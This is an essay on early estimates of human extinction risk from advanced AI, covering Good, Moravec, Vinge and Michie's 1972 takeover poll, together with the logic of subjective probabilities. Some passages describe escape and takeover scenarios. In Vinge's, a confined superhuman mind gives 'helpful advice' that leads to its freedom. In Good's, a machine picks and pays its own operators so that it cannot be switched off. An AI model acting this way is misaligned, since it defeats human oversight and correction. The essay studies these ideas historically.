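# Early estimates of human extinction risk from advanced AI, 1965 to 2004

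## What an estimate of extinction risk states

Between 1965 and 2004 a small number of philosophers, scientists and inventors asked whether humanity would survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, and a few of them gave numerical estimates. The two best-known estimates appear in the same sentence of Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reported that the Canadian philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at "at least 30 percent", while the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

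Leslie's and Kurzweil's figures are compatible, although one sounds pessimistic and the other optimistic. A better than even chance of survival means a risk below 50 percent, so someone who put the risk at 40 percent could agree with both men. Whether they disagreed depends on what each number is a probability of, and Joy's sentence leaves most of that open, because it gives no period and does not define "making it through". Joy was asking about nuclear weapons and several newer technologies together, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) alone.

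### A number for a belief

An actuary's estimate of the chance that a house will burn down this year is the proportion of houses that burn down in a year, which philosophers call a frequency. A subjective probability instead measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The classic way to define it exactly is with a bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks 30 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 has a subjective probability of 0.3 for the event.

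Such beliefs have to obey some rules. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and a person prices a ticket on either one at less than the two separate tickets together. An opponent can buy the combined ticket from that person, sell them the two separate tickets, and profit whatever happens. But the rules only require that one person's probabilities be consistent with each other, so two people can put 1 percent and 90 percent on the same event without either breaking the rules. Estimates of the risk from AI do vary this widely. In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

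Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. The usual solution is to ask what price a person would consider fair for such a bet, without anyone placing it. This gives the number a meaning, but the person loses nothing by answering carelessly. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction by 2100 that can never yield a reward. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that the site asks its users to answer in good faith.

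An estimate of human extinction risk cannot come from counting past human extinctions, because there are none. A coin tossed once has a record of all heads or none, whatever its bias, and the record of a single surviving species is about as informative. Counting extinctions across a wider class does not help much either, because the frequency depends on the class chosen. Humans are a species of mammal, a class with a long record of extinctions, but they are also the only known species to have built nuclear weapons. Beard and colleagues discuss a further problem under the name "anthropic shadow". Because an extinct species leaves no observers, any surviving observers would find that their own species had never gone extinct, however great the danger had been.

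Humanity's survival so far is some evidence about the risk from natural hazards, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in an interview, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Humans have lived through roughly 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore presumably far below 1 percent a century, even if the anthropic shadow somewhat weakens the inference. This kind of argument can't be made about machines that nobody has yet built.

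This is why every early figure, like the later ones, is a statement of belief. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that attach probabilities to catastrophes of this order. Forty-five percent relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument, and that group included every source on AI. They rate individual opinion poorly on its handling of uncertainty, partly because so few people who give a number also say how sure they are of it. Phrases such as "at least 30 percent" and "better than even" give only a bound. A bound is reasonable when a belief is too vague for a single probability, but it doesn't show how far above or below the bound the belief lies.

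### Outcome, causes, period, condition

A subjective probability is a belief about some particular thing, and four details fix what the thing is.

An estimate of extinction risk specifies an outcome, the death of all humans. This is harder to bring about than ordinary talk of doom suggests, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a case for extinction must therefore explain why intervention, adaptation and bare survival would all fail, while a case for an enormous disaster need not.

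An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition, which the Alignment Forum's *existential risk* quotes, covers the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide tyranny that never ended would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it.

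A collapse of civilisation is neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe if survivors rebuild after a few centuries, however many people die. If recovery is impossible, the collapse is an existential catastrophe even if humans survive.

Takeover means that machines gain lasting control of human affairs. It may end in extinction, or it may leave people alive and even prosperous but without any say in what happens to them, which Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment. AI could also cause extinction without a takeover, since people could use an obedient machine to design a weapon that kills everyone. The probability of takeover could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of extinction by AI.

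Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, which also makes it unclear who has to survive for humanity to avoid extinction. Joy doubted that the result would be human in any sense we understand. A future with minds running on computers and no biological people looks like survival on Kurzweil's view and very possibly like extinction on Joy's. Bostrom's wording does not resolve the question, because it refers to intelligent life and not to humans.

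More recent questions often combine several outcomes. A 2023 survey, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who thinks AI takeover likely and extinction nearly impossible will give a high answer, and so will one who expects everybody to die. The popular shorthand "p(doom)", for a person's probability of catastrophe from AI, has the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among its meanings.

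An all-cause estimate is a probability of extinction from every danger together, with no separate figure for AI. Most figures from before 2005 are all-cause estimates, so it is a mistake to quote them as probabilities that AI will kill everyone. Leslie's 30 percent is the clearest example. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of his book in Times Higher Education, reproduces his list of dangers, which runs from nuclear war and disease to supernovae and an unwillingness to rear children. "Disasters connected with computers" is one of 23 entries, which are followed by a further group of risks from religion and philosophy. Even that entry covers more than AI. In a newspaper article of the same year, *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie's worries about computers included their control of nuclear weapons and the breakdown of information systems, as well as the replacement of people by intelligent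 machines. If a faulty computer started a nuclear war, it would be hard to say which entry the deaths belonged under.

An estimate of extinction risk from all causes sets an upper limit on the risk of extinction from AI over the same period, because extinction by AI is one way of going extinct. This holds only if the estimate is a definite number or an upper bound. "At least 30 percent" is a lower bound, so it sets no upper limit. A limit on extinction risk also does not apply to the risk of AI takeover, which people might survive.

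The time horizon, the period that an estimate covers, is the detail most easily lost when an estimate is quoted. Leslie's figure of 30 percent refers to the next five centuries, but Joy's sentence leaves this out, and a reader could easily take the number for a risk within a lifetime. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about 7 percent in each, since a 93 percent chance of surviving each century gives about a 70 percent chance of surviving all five. But the risk might peak when some new technology arrives and fall once people learn to live with it, and then most of the 30 percent could belong to the first hundred years. Estimates are even harder to compare when they differ in both outcome and period. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives Leslie's figure next to one from Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who thought the odds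 "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would last to the end of this century. Rees's number is higher and covers a much shorter period, but it refers to the end of present civilisation rather than the extinction of the species.

Finally, an estimate may be conditional, meaning that it holds only on some assumption. The assumption that matters most here is that somebody builds superhuman AI, a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. To turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, multiply it by the probability of the condition, then add whatever risk remains if the condition fails:

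P(extinction) = P(AI) × P(extinction given AI) + P(no AI) × P(extinction given no AI)

Real surveys use conditional questions. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents to a 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. A respondent who thought such AI very unlikely could give that answer and still consider the overall risk small. Multiplying the probability of the condition by the conditional probability works for one person's estimates but can mislead for a group's, because, as Beard and colleagues point out, the product of the group's two medians may be far from its median for extinction itself.

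Some conditions concern what people do about the danger. A forecaster might assume that nobody tries to prevent the disaster, assume that people take about as much care as they do now, or guess how the world will respond. Each approach gives a different number. An author who publishes a frightening figure as a warning presumably hopes to change the response.

### One set of beliefs, several figures

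An invented forecaster shows how much these details matter. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superhuman AI this century. If it comes, she gives a 20 percent chance that it wipes out humanity before the century ends, and a further 20 percent chance that it takes over and leaves people alive. She also believes that other dangers, such as war and disease, carry a 5 percent risk of extinction in any century that AI has not already ended. She could truthfully give any of these answers:

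| Question put to her | Her answer | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI this century, if superhuman AI is built | 20% | stated directly |
| Extinction by AI this century | 10% | 0.5 × 0.2 |
| Extinction by AI, or takeover with survivors, this century | 20% | 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) |
| Extinction from any cause this century | 14.5% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) |
| Extinction from any cause in five centuries, if the AI danger falls only in this one | 30% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.95⁵) |
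| Extinction from any cause in five centuries, if every century is as dangerous as this one | 54% | 1 − 0.855⁵ |

Her figures range from 10 to 54 percent, though she has not changed her mind about this century. Two of the answers are 20 percent but mean different things. She would agree with Kurzweil that humanity has a better than even chance of surviving the present century, but she would not say the same of five equally dangerous centuries.

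Nobody can tell from the total alone how much risk a forecaster assigns to AI. Her 30 percent over five centuries includes a 10 percent risk from AI. A second forecaster who thinks that AI poses no danger, but that war and disease together carry a 7 percent risk every century, would also arrive at 30 percent.

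## Good, Moravec and Vinge: forecasts of superhuman machines without odds of extinction

The statistician I. J. Good, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge all published dates or odds for the arrival of superhuman machines. All three also wrote about the end of the human race, but in their best-known writings none of them estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct after such machines arrived.

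### Good's intelligence explosion

Good broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and ended his career at Virginia Tech. He had most of his idea by 1959. In a passage from that year, he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought it would lead either to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, reprints the passage.

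Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* discusses more everyday problems. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary maker James Barrat quotes Good's view that intelligent machines could give useful political and economic advice. They would have to, he thought, because their existence would lead to overpopulation once disease was eliminated, and to unemployment as cheap robots replaced workers.

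Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) set out the full argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human engineer and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat fairly complains that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition.

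Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. A machine that outdoes every human designer can perhaps improve on itself at least once, but his argument doesn't show that later improvements would be as large. If each gain were half the previous one, the total would never exceed twice the first gain. Machines might still end up far beyond people, but that would depend on the size of the first gain.

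Good gave more attention to whether anyone would bother to build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed about a machine of ordinary ability, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

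Good's paper contains one statement of odds. He considered it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make. This doesn't amount to better than even odds of a machine under human control, even though he had made the second part conditional on the machine being docile. In the version that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, his stated reason is that the machine will cause an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't return to whether it will be docile. Nobody built the machine by the end of the century, which counts against his forecast, though not heavily, because anyone who gives many predictions a 55 percent chance should expect nearly half of them to fail.

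Good opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes him to mean that people faced so many dangers, including the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save them. Good thought extinction was more likely without the machine than with it, but he gave no probability for either case.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

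Good is also well known for having changed his mind. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) tells the story in a review of Barrat's book. By Barrat's account, hardly anyone had seen the evidence before he did. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his friend and former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy.

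In a document that Barrat quotes at length, Good recalled writing the opening sentence of his 1965 paper during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* confirms the award and includes biography, but not this remark. The only evidence for the reversal is therefore a single document held by one author, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

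"Suspects" is also tentative, and Good gave no probability. Gray explains that Good had come to expect machines to rewrite their own programming, escape control and perhaps destroy people inadvertently. That may be right, but in the lines Barrat quotes, the only reason Good gives is international competition.

Good had considered extinction long before 1998. In 1959 he named extermination as one of two outcomes, and in a gloomier 1970 paper, quoted by lukeprog, he explained why people could not count on switching the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He also imagined machines taking over and people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct". By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome was likelier, but the size of that change is unknown because he had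 never given odds.

### Moravec's argument from computer power

Moravec worked on robot vision at Stanford, where his programs took several minutes to process each picture from a vehicle's camera. He came to think AI had disappointed people mainly because computers were too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated in two ways how much faster they needed to be.

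Moravec based his first estimate on the eye. He worked out from anatomy that human vision carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one. That makes human vision 1.6 million times faster, which Moravec reduced to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He based the second estimate on the brain's neurons. He assumed there were 40 billion, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 processed about 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, which Moravec gave as about a million.

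The remaining question was price. A computer slightly weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to $1 million. If software kept pace, he expected machines that think as well as people to begin appearing in about ten years, and to cost no more than a pocket calculator 15 years later.

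The machines did not appear, as Moravec openly acknowledged. In the preface to a later book, Moravec (1998) recalled that he had promised human competence in twenty years in updates of an early article, then "rescheduled" it for forty in his book *Mind Children* (1988), though on a $10,000 personal computer. His later forecasts kept roughly to that date. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) predicted reasoning robots with human abilities between 2030 and 2040, after generations of robots resembling reptiles, mammals and primates. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) gave 2040.

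By then he had a simpler calculation. The retina detects edges or motion in about a million small regions, ten times a second in each, and good software needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second. In 1993 he had started from the same figure for the retina and arrived at ten trillion for the brain. The tenfold increase barely affected the date, because computer power for a given price was doubling every year, and at that rate it grows tenfold in a little over three years.

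Errors about the brain therefore change the forecast little. It depends much more on the assumption that enough computing power leads to intelligence. Moravec accepted that this assumption could be wrong, in which case robots would still lack some skill even when they had computers as powerful as a brain. The computer scientist Rob Kling raised another doubt at a 1999 symposium at Indiana University called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?". According to a Los Angeles Times report of the event, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, Kling said that industry wanted machines for specific and limited tasks, and he asked who was supposed to build the superintelligent ones. Both objections bear on whether and when the machine arrives, but they don't help to settle what happens to people afterwards.

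In 1978, Moravec calmly predicted that machines would replace humans. He argued that even machines only as clever as people would cost less to make and maintain, work without tiring, operate well in space and be able to redesign themselves. Human settlers would become a "parasitic drag" on their machines, so communities with fewer people would expand faster. Eventually the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe. Moravec advised against resisting this. He thought a virus or an asteroid would eventually wipe out humanity, and that more capable offspring would handle such threats better. They could also store the information in human minds and genes, and bring people back if the occasion arose.

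He offered "the egomaniacs among us" a way out. A surgeon, probably a robot, would replace a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one small clump of neurons at a time, checking at each stage that the patient noticed no difference. Once the whole mind was running on a machine, it could run a thousand times faster, copy itself and travel by radio.

### Whether replacement counts as extinction

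If extinction means the death of all humans, peaceful replacement by machines counts as extinction, even if people are proud of their successors. But Moravec did not always predict replacement. The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while the number of people stays the same, if the machines multiply fast enough. *Mind Children* was blunter. A sentence in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s* describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though Moravec insisted that this was "not oblivion".

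Moravec's forecasts changed over time, so a claim that he predicted extinction needs to specify which forecast it means. In his later forecasts, people survive and live rather well. In 1993 he expected them to live on taxes from robot companies, with a retirement age falling gradually towards birth. Only humans would vote, and they would build obedience to the law into the companies' software. Anyone who wanted to become a robot would have to give up their legal rights and leave Earth. Competition in space would be fierce, and machines or former humans that failed to keep up would probably be eaten. He thought this might be the usual fate of people who left Earth too late.

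The answer can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that somebody will build machines like Moravec's. If they do, she expects one of four outcomes:

| Outcome if somebody builds the machines | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | 10% |
| People dwindle away and machines carry on their culture | 15% |
| Everyone transfers their mind to a machine | 25% |
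| Biological humans live on | 50% |

Leaving other dangers aside, her probability of extinction is 40 percent if only biological humans count as survivors, since 0.8 × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) = 0.4. It falls to 20 percent if people who transfer their minds also count as human, and to 8 percent if machines that inherit human culture count too.

According to the Los Angeles Times, people who welcomed replacement called the instinctive revulsion against it "species chauvinism". The charge has some force if the successors have lives worth living, but much less if they aren't conscious. The same report cites the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers follow instructions without grasping any meaning. If correct, this would make it doubtful that a mind could survive Moravec's surgery.

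Good had seen the problem in 1970. He wrote that if machines could not be conscious, a society of them would be only a "zombie world", complex and interesting but with nobody to take an interest. He assigned it a utility of zero and preferred it to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, whose utility he thought was negative. However, the probability of extinction depends on whether replacement by machines counts as extinction, not on whether it would be bad. John Leslie later discussed whether it would be bad in a reply to those who welcome replacement.

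### Vinge's singularity

Vinge was more frightened than Moravec and more specific about dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. This range resembles a forecaster's interval, but he gave no percentage, so "surprised" could mean that he put the chance of a date inside it at 70 percent or at 95. It is also unclear whether the remaining probability includes the possibility that the event never happens.

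Vinge took seriously the possibility that hardware progress would level off before computers matched the brain. A minority of participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge also listed routes to superhuman intelligence that did not need a thinking machine in the usual sense. Computer networks might "wake up", or people might enhance themselves through computers or biology. His dates are therefore for superhuman intelligence of any kind, and a forecast for AI alone would have to be later or less confident.

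Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge also argued that governments could not prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brought such a competitive advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Good gave the same reason five years later.

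The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them physically or by building rules into them. Vinge rejected both. To argue against physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the masters would give the prisoner nearly two years to think, and over years of its own time the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called this kind of mind, which is human but runs faster, "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and he doubted that even a thousand years of dog thoughts would amount to one human insight.

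He objected to rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. His argument about confinement is persuasive as long as somebody acts on the machine's advice, but it doesn't establish how often an escape would end in disaster. His argument about rules depends on the assumption that safety always reduces performance. Moravec assumed nearly the opposite in the same year, expecting companies with the law built into them to be both trustworthy and rich.

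Vinge wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", but gave no indication of how likely it was. He was more frightened that superhuman minds might use beings of human intelligence as people use animals, keeping them as components, some only to process signals. He also described a golden age in which humans become their own successors and live for as long as the universe allows. All of these futures are consistent with his statement in the paper's abstract that "the human era will be ended", although it sounds like a prediction of extinction.

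### Warwick and de Garis

Two later researchers were at least as alarmed. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would surpass people and come to dominate them. Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, expected a war between people who wanted to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. He used the word "gigadeath" for the war's death toll, which is separate from its likelihood. Neither man seems to have published a numerical probability of extinction before 2005, although both gave many interviews and one of these may contain a figure.

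### Why the machine got a date and the outcome did not

The price of computing had fallen steadily for decades, so Moravec and Vinge could estimate the brain's computing power and extend the trend to the year when computers would match it. They had no comparable data for predicting what would happen afterwards, because there is no record of a species building something more intelligent than itself.

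They also thought that nobody could predict the outcome. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Julius Lukasiewicz, whom lukeprog quotes from 1974, thought it unlikely that a merely intelligent person could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. Vinge made this unpredictability part of what he meant by the singularity. But it is a poor reason for giving no probability. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves but can be almost certain of losing. A subjective probability expresses ignorance as well as knowledge, and Good, a lifelong Bayesian, knew that better than most people. A friend told Barrat that Good had given a probability for the existence of God, which he raised late in life from zero to 0.1.

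A better reason is that the outcome depended on choices nobody had yet made. Good wanted people to give machines the right aims, and Vinge hoped they could still influence the conditions under which the singularity began, so any estimate would have had to include a guess about whether people would listen. Good also didn't need a number for his immediate purpose. In 1970 he argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon justified discussing safeguards, because the consequences would be enormous, and he wanted an association to consider them. Moravec had less reason than either to calculate a risk, since he regarded the machines as humanity's children and did not consider their inheritance a disaster.

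Other people still asked for a numerical estimate. At a 1972 meeting, computer scientists who had read Good's paper answered a poll on machine takeover.

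## The 1972 poll of computer scientists on machine takeover

Donald Michie directed one of Britain's main AI laboratories, at the University of Edinburgh, and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park. In 1972 he wrote a short questionnaire on when machines would be as intelligent as adult humans and how great the risk was that they would eventually take over. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) reported the results in *Nature* on 23 February. No earlier survey of specialists on human-level AI is known.

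### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie first used the questionnaire at a conference on the social implications of machine intelligence, held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. Powell reconstructed the meeting in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), using Michie's papers and the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it. Michie had spent almost two years arranging the conference, and the reading he chose included Good's 1965 paper and a pessimistic article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who later became the field's best-known internal critic.

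Ten men took part. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop where AI got its name, came from Stanford with Cordell Green. Peter Landin came from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Four others worked in industry: Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The other two were Michie and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, but the villa's director, William Olson, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

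Michie gave each participant two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would have roughly the intelligence of adult humans and when there would be significant industrial spin-off. He also asked whether machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, cause it to atrophy or leave it unaffected, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Comparing the two copies would have shown whether five days of discussion had changed anyone's mind, but Powell doesn't report the answers to either.

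The published results come from a larger group of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article does not make clear whether he ran this poll himself. Powell found the questionnaire and identifies it as the same survey, which largely settles the matter. Nobody has established whether the ten men at the villa were among the 67.

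### When machines would match people

Michie published the timeline answers as a graph with four curves. One showed how many years people expected to wait for a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". The others concerned industrial spin-off, contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain, and contributions from the study of the brain to machine intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the numbers for the first curve. They add up to 63, so four of the 67 respondents apparently left the question blank.

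| Years until adult human level | Respondents | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

Other accounts of the poll differ slightly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read the points on Michie's graph as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent. Those figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people mislabeled as percentages. A conference paper of August 1973 by Oscar Firschein and three colleagues also contains a table of timeline answers. AI Impacts thinks the table comes from the same poll, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second survey confirming the first.

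The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. The poll doesn't support the reputation of AI researchers of the period for wild optimism. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares it with ten surveys made since 2005, most of which had medians twenty to forty years ahead. Michie's median was the third most distant of the eleven. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, writes that one might have expected people in 1972 to be more hopeful than their successors, who had seen several more decades of research fail to produce human-level AI.

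The reputation rests largely on public statements. AI Impacts found six published predictions from before 1980, and all of them gave a wait shorter than thirty years, the median for its whole collection. If early and late predictions were alike, the chance of this would be about the same as tossing six heads in a row, or less than 2 percent. But people usually choose whether to publish a prediction, and often do so because it is exciting. Michie's respondents outnumbered these six predictions ten to one and included people who might never have volunteered a prediction.

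The comparison is limited because Michie seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between twenty years and fifty. As Grace points out, someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to fifty, which would make the group look more cautious than it was. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine, the end of the century, was 28 years away and also fell in this gap. Between 17 and 37 of the 63 respondents could have shared his expectation, depending on what those who chose fifty years had in mind.

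Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* notes that Michie also seems not to have asked how confident people were. One respondent may have chosen fifty years because they thought success by then was as likely as not, and another because they thought it nearly certain. The poll therefore shows that 37 of the 63 respondents chose 2022 or an earlier date, but not what probability the group gave to human-level machines by then. If those 37 meant their answers as best guesses, they were too early, since no machine matched adults in all areas in 2022.

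The poll is also weak evidence of what researchers thought in the 1950s and 1960s, when they may well have been as optimistic as people suppose. By 1972 they had some experience of how hard the work was. In his article, Michie described a robot at Stanford that could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, by touch alone. He thought a trip to the tobacconist would be much harder for a machine than the Apollo computer's trip to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and no programmer could prepare for everything.

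### "Negligible", "substantial" and "overwhelming"

Michie reported the takeover result in one sentence, without a table or graph. Of the people who answered a question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

Any probability derived from these answers depends almost entirely on the numbers assigned to the words "negligible", "substantial" and "overwhelming". Suppose that 60 people answered, and that 30 said negligible, 25 substantial and five overwhelming. If the three words meant 0.1, 10 and 60 percent, the average risk would be about 9 percent. If they meant 5, 50 and 95 percent, it would be about 31 percent. Both readings are plausible, since people call a one in ten chance of a house fire substantial and might well call a 5 percent chance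 of rain negligible.

The median does not help because, when about half of a group chooses the lowest answer, a handful of votes decides whether the median is "negligible" or "substantial". The scale also had no option for a risk that was small but worth worrying about. In 1970, Good wanted safeguards discussed even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, so he would have found the question hard to answer.

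The question was vague in other ways too. "Ultimate" sets no time horizon, so a respondent could have been thinking of the year 2000 or of the distant future. It is also unclear whether respondents were meant to assume that someone would build the machines. Some could have called the risk negligible because they doubted that human-level AI was possible, and others because they expected such machines but trusted people to control them.

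The question also did not mention extinction, and Michie's article does not define "takeover". The article comes closest when it describes computer networks that might one day run a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, police, banks and hospitals. Michie feared that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or could control. A respondent who pictured this kind of dependence could reasonably have called the risk substantial without expecting anyone to die.

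On another question, most respondents thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. This is compatible with the takeover result, and some people may have expected both. People might disagree, for example, about whether life under the robot companies Moravec later described, with obedient machines doing the work, would be an enhancement or a takeover.

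It is hard to know how well the result represents the field. Michie did not say how he chose the respondents. Sixty-seven may be the number of people he asked or only the number who replied, so the response rate is unknown. He also did not say how many answered the takeover question, and his phrase "of those replying" suggests that some did not.

The missing answers could matter a great deal. If only 40 of the 67 answered and half of them said "negligible", the true share who considered the risk negligible could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. It would be 70 percent if the other 27 skipped the question because they thought it silly, and 30 percent if they were worried but could not choose a word.

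Michie wrote that there was as yet no objective basis for predicting the development of machine intelligence or its effects on society, and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion". The takeover answers show only that in 1972 a good number of the people trying to build intelligent machines, perhaps half of those willing to answer, did not consider the risk of a takeover negligible.

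### The dangers on the list

Green's unpublished outline of the Serbelloni discussions, which Powell found among Michie's papers, gives a better idea of what worried people in the field. The group listed a loss of freedom as decisions passed from people to machines, and a loss of control because people could no longer understand complex systems. They imagined networks that ran cities with no regard for human values. They also feared that machine intelligence would help "political megalomaniacs", or let a democracy tyrannise its citizens through better methods of detection, persuasion and coercion. The list also included international "cut-throat competition", which Good gave decades later as his reason for expecting the machines to win.

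Several of these dangers come from people using obedient machines for bad ends, and none is extinction. The group also discussed people "merging" with intelligent computers to form mixed societies, but Green recorded this separately, as something whose merits were in dispute. Anyone who considered such a merger the end of humanity would have put it at the top of the list of dangers.

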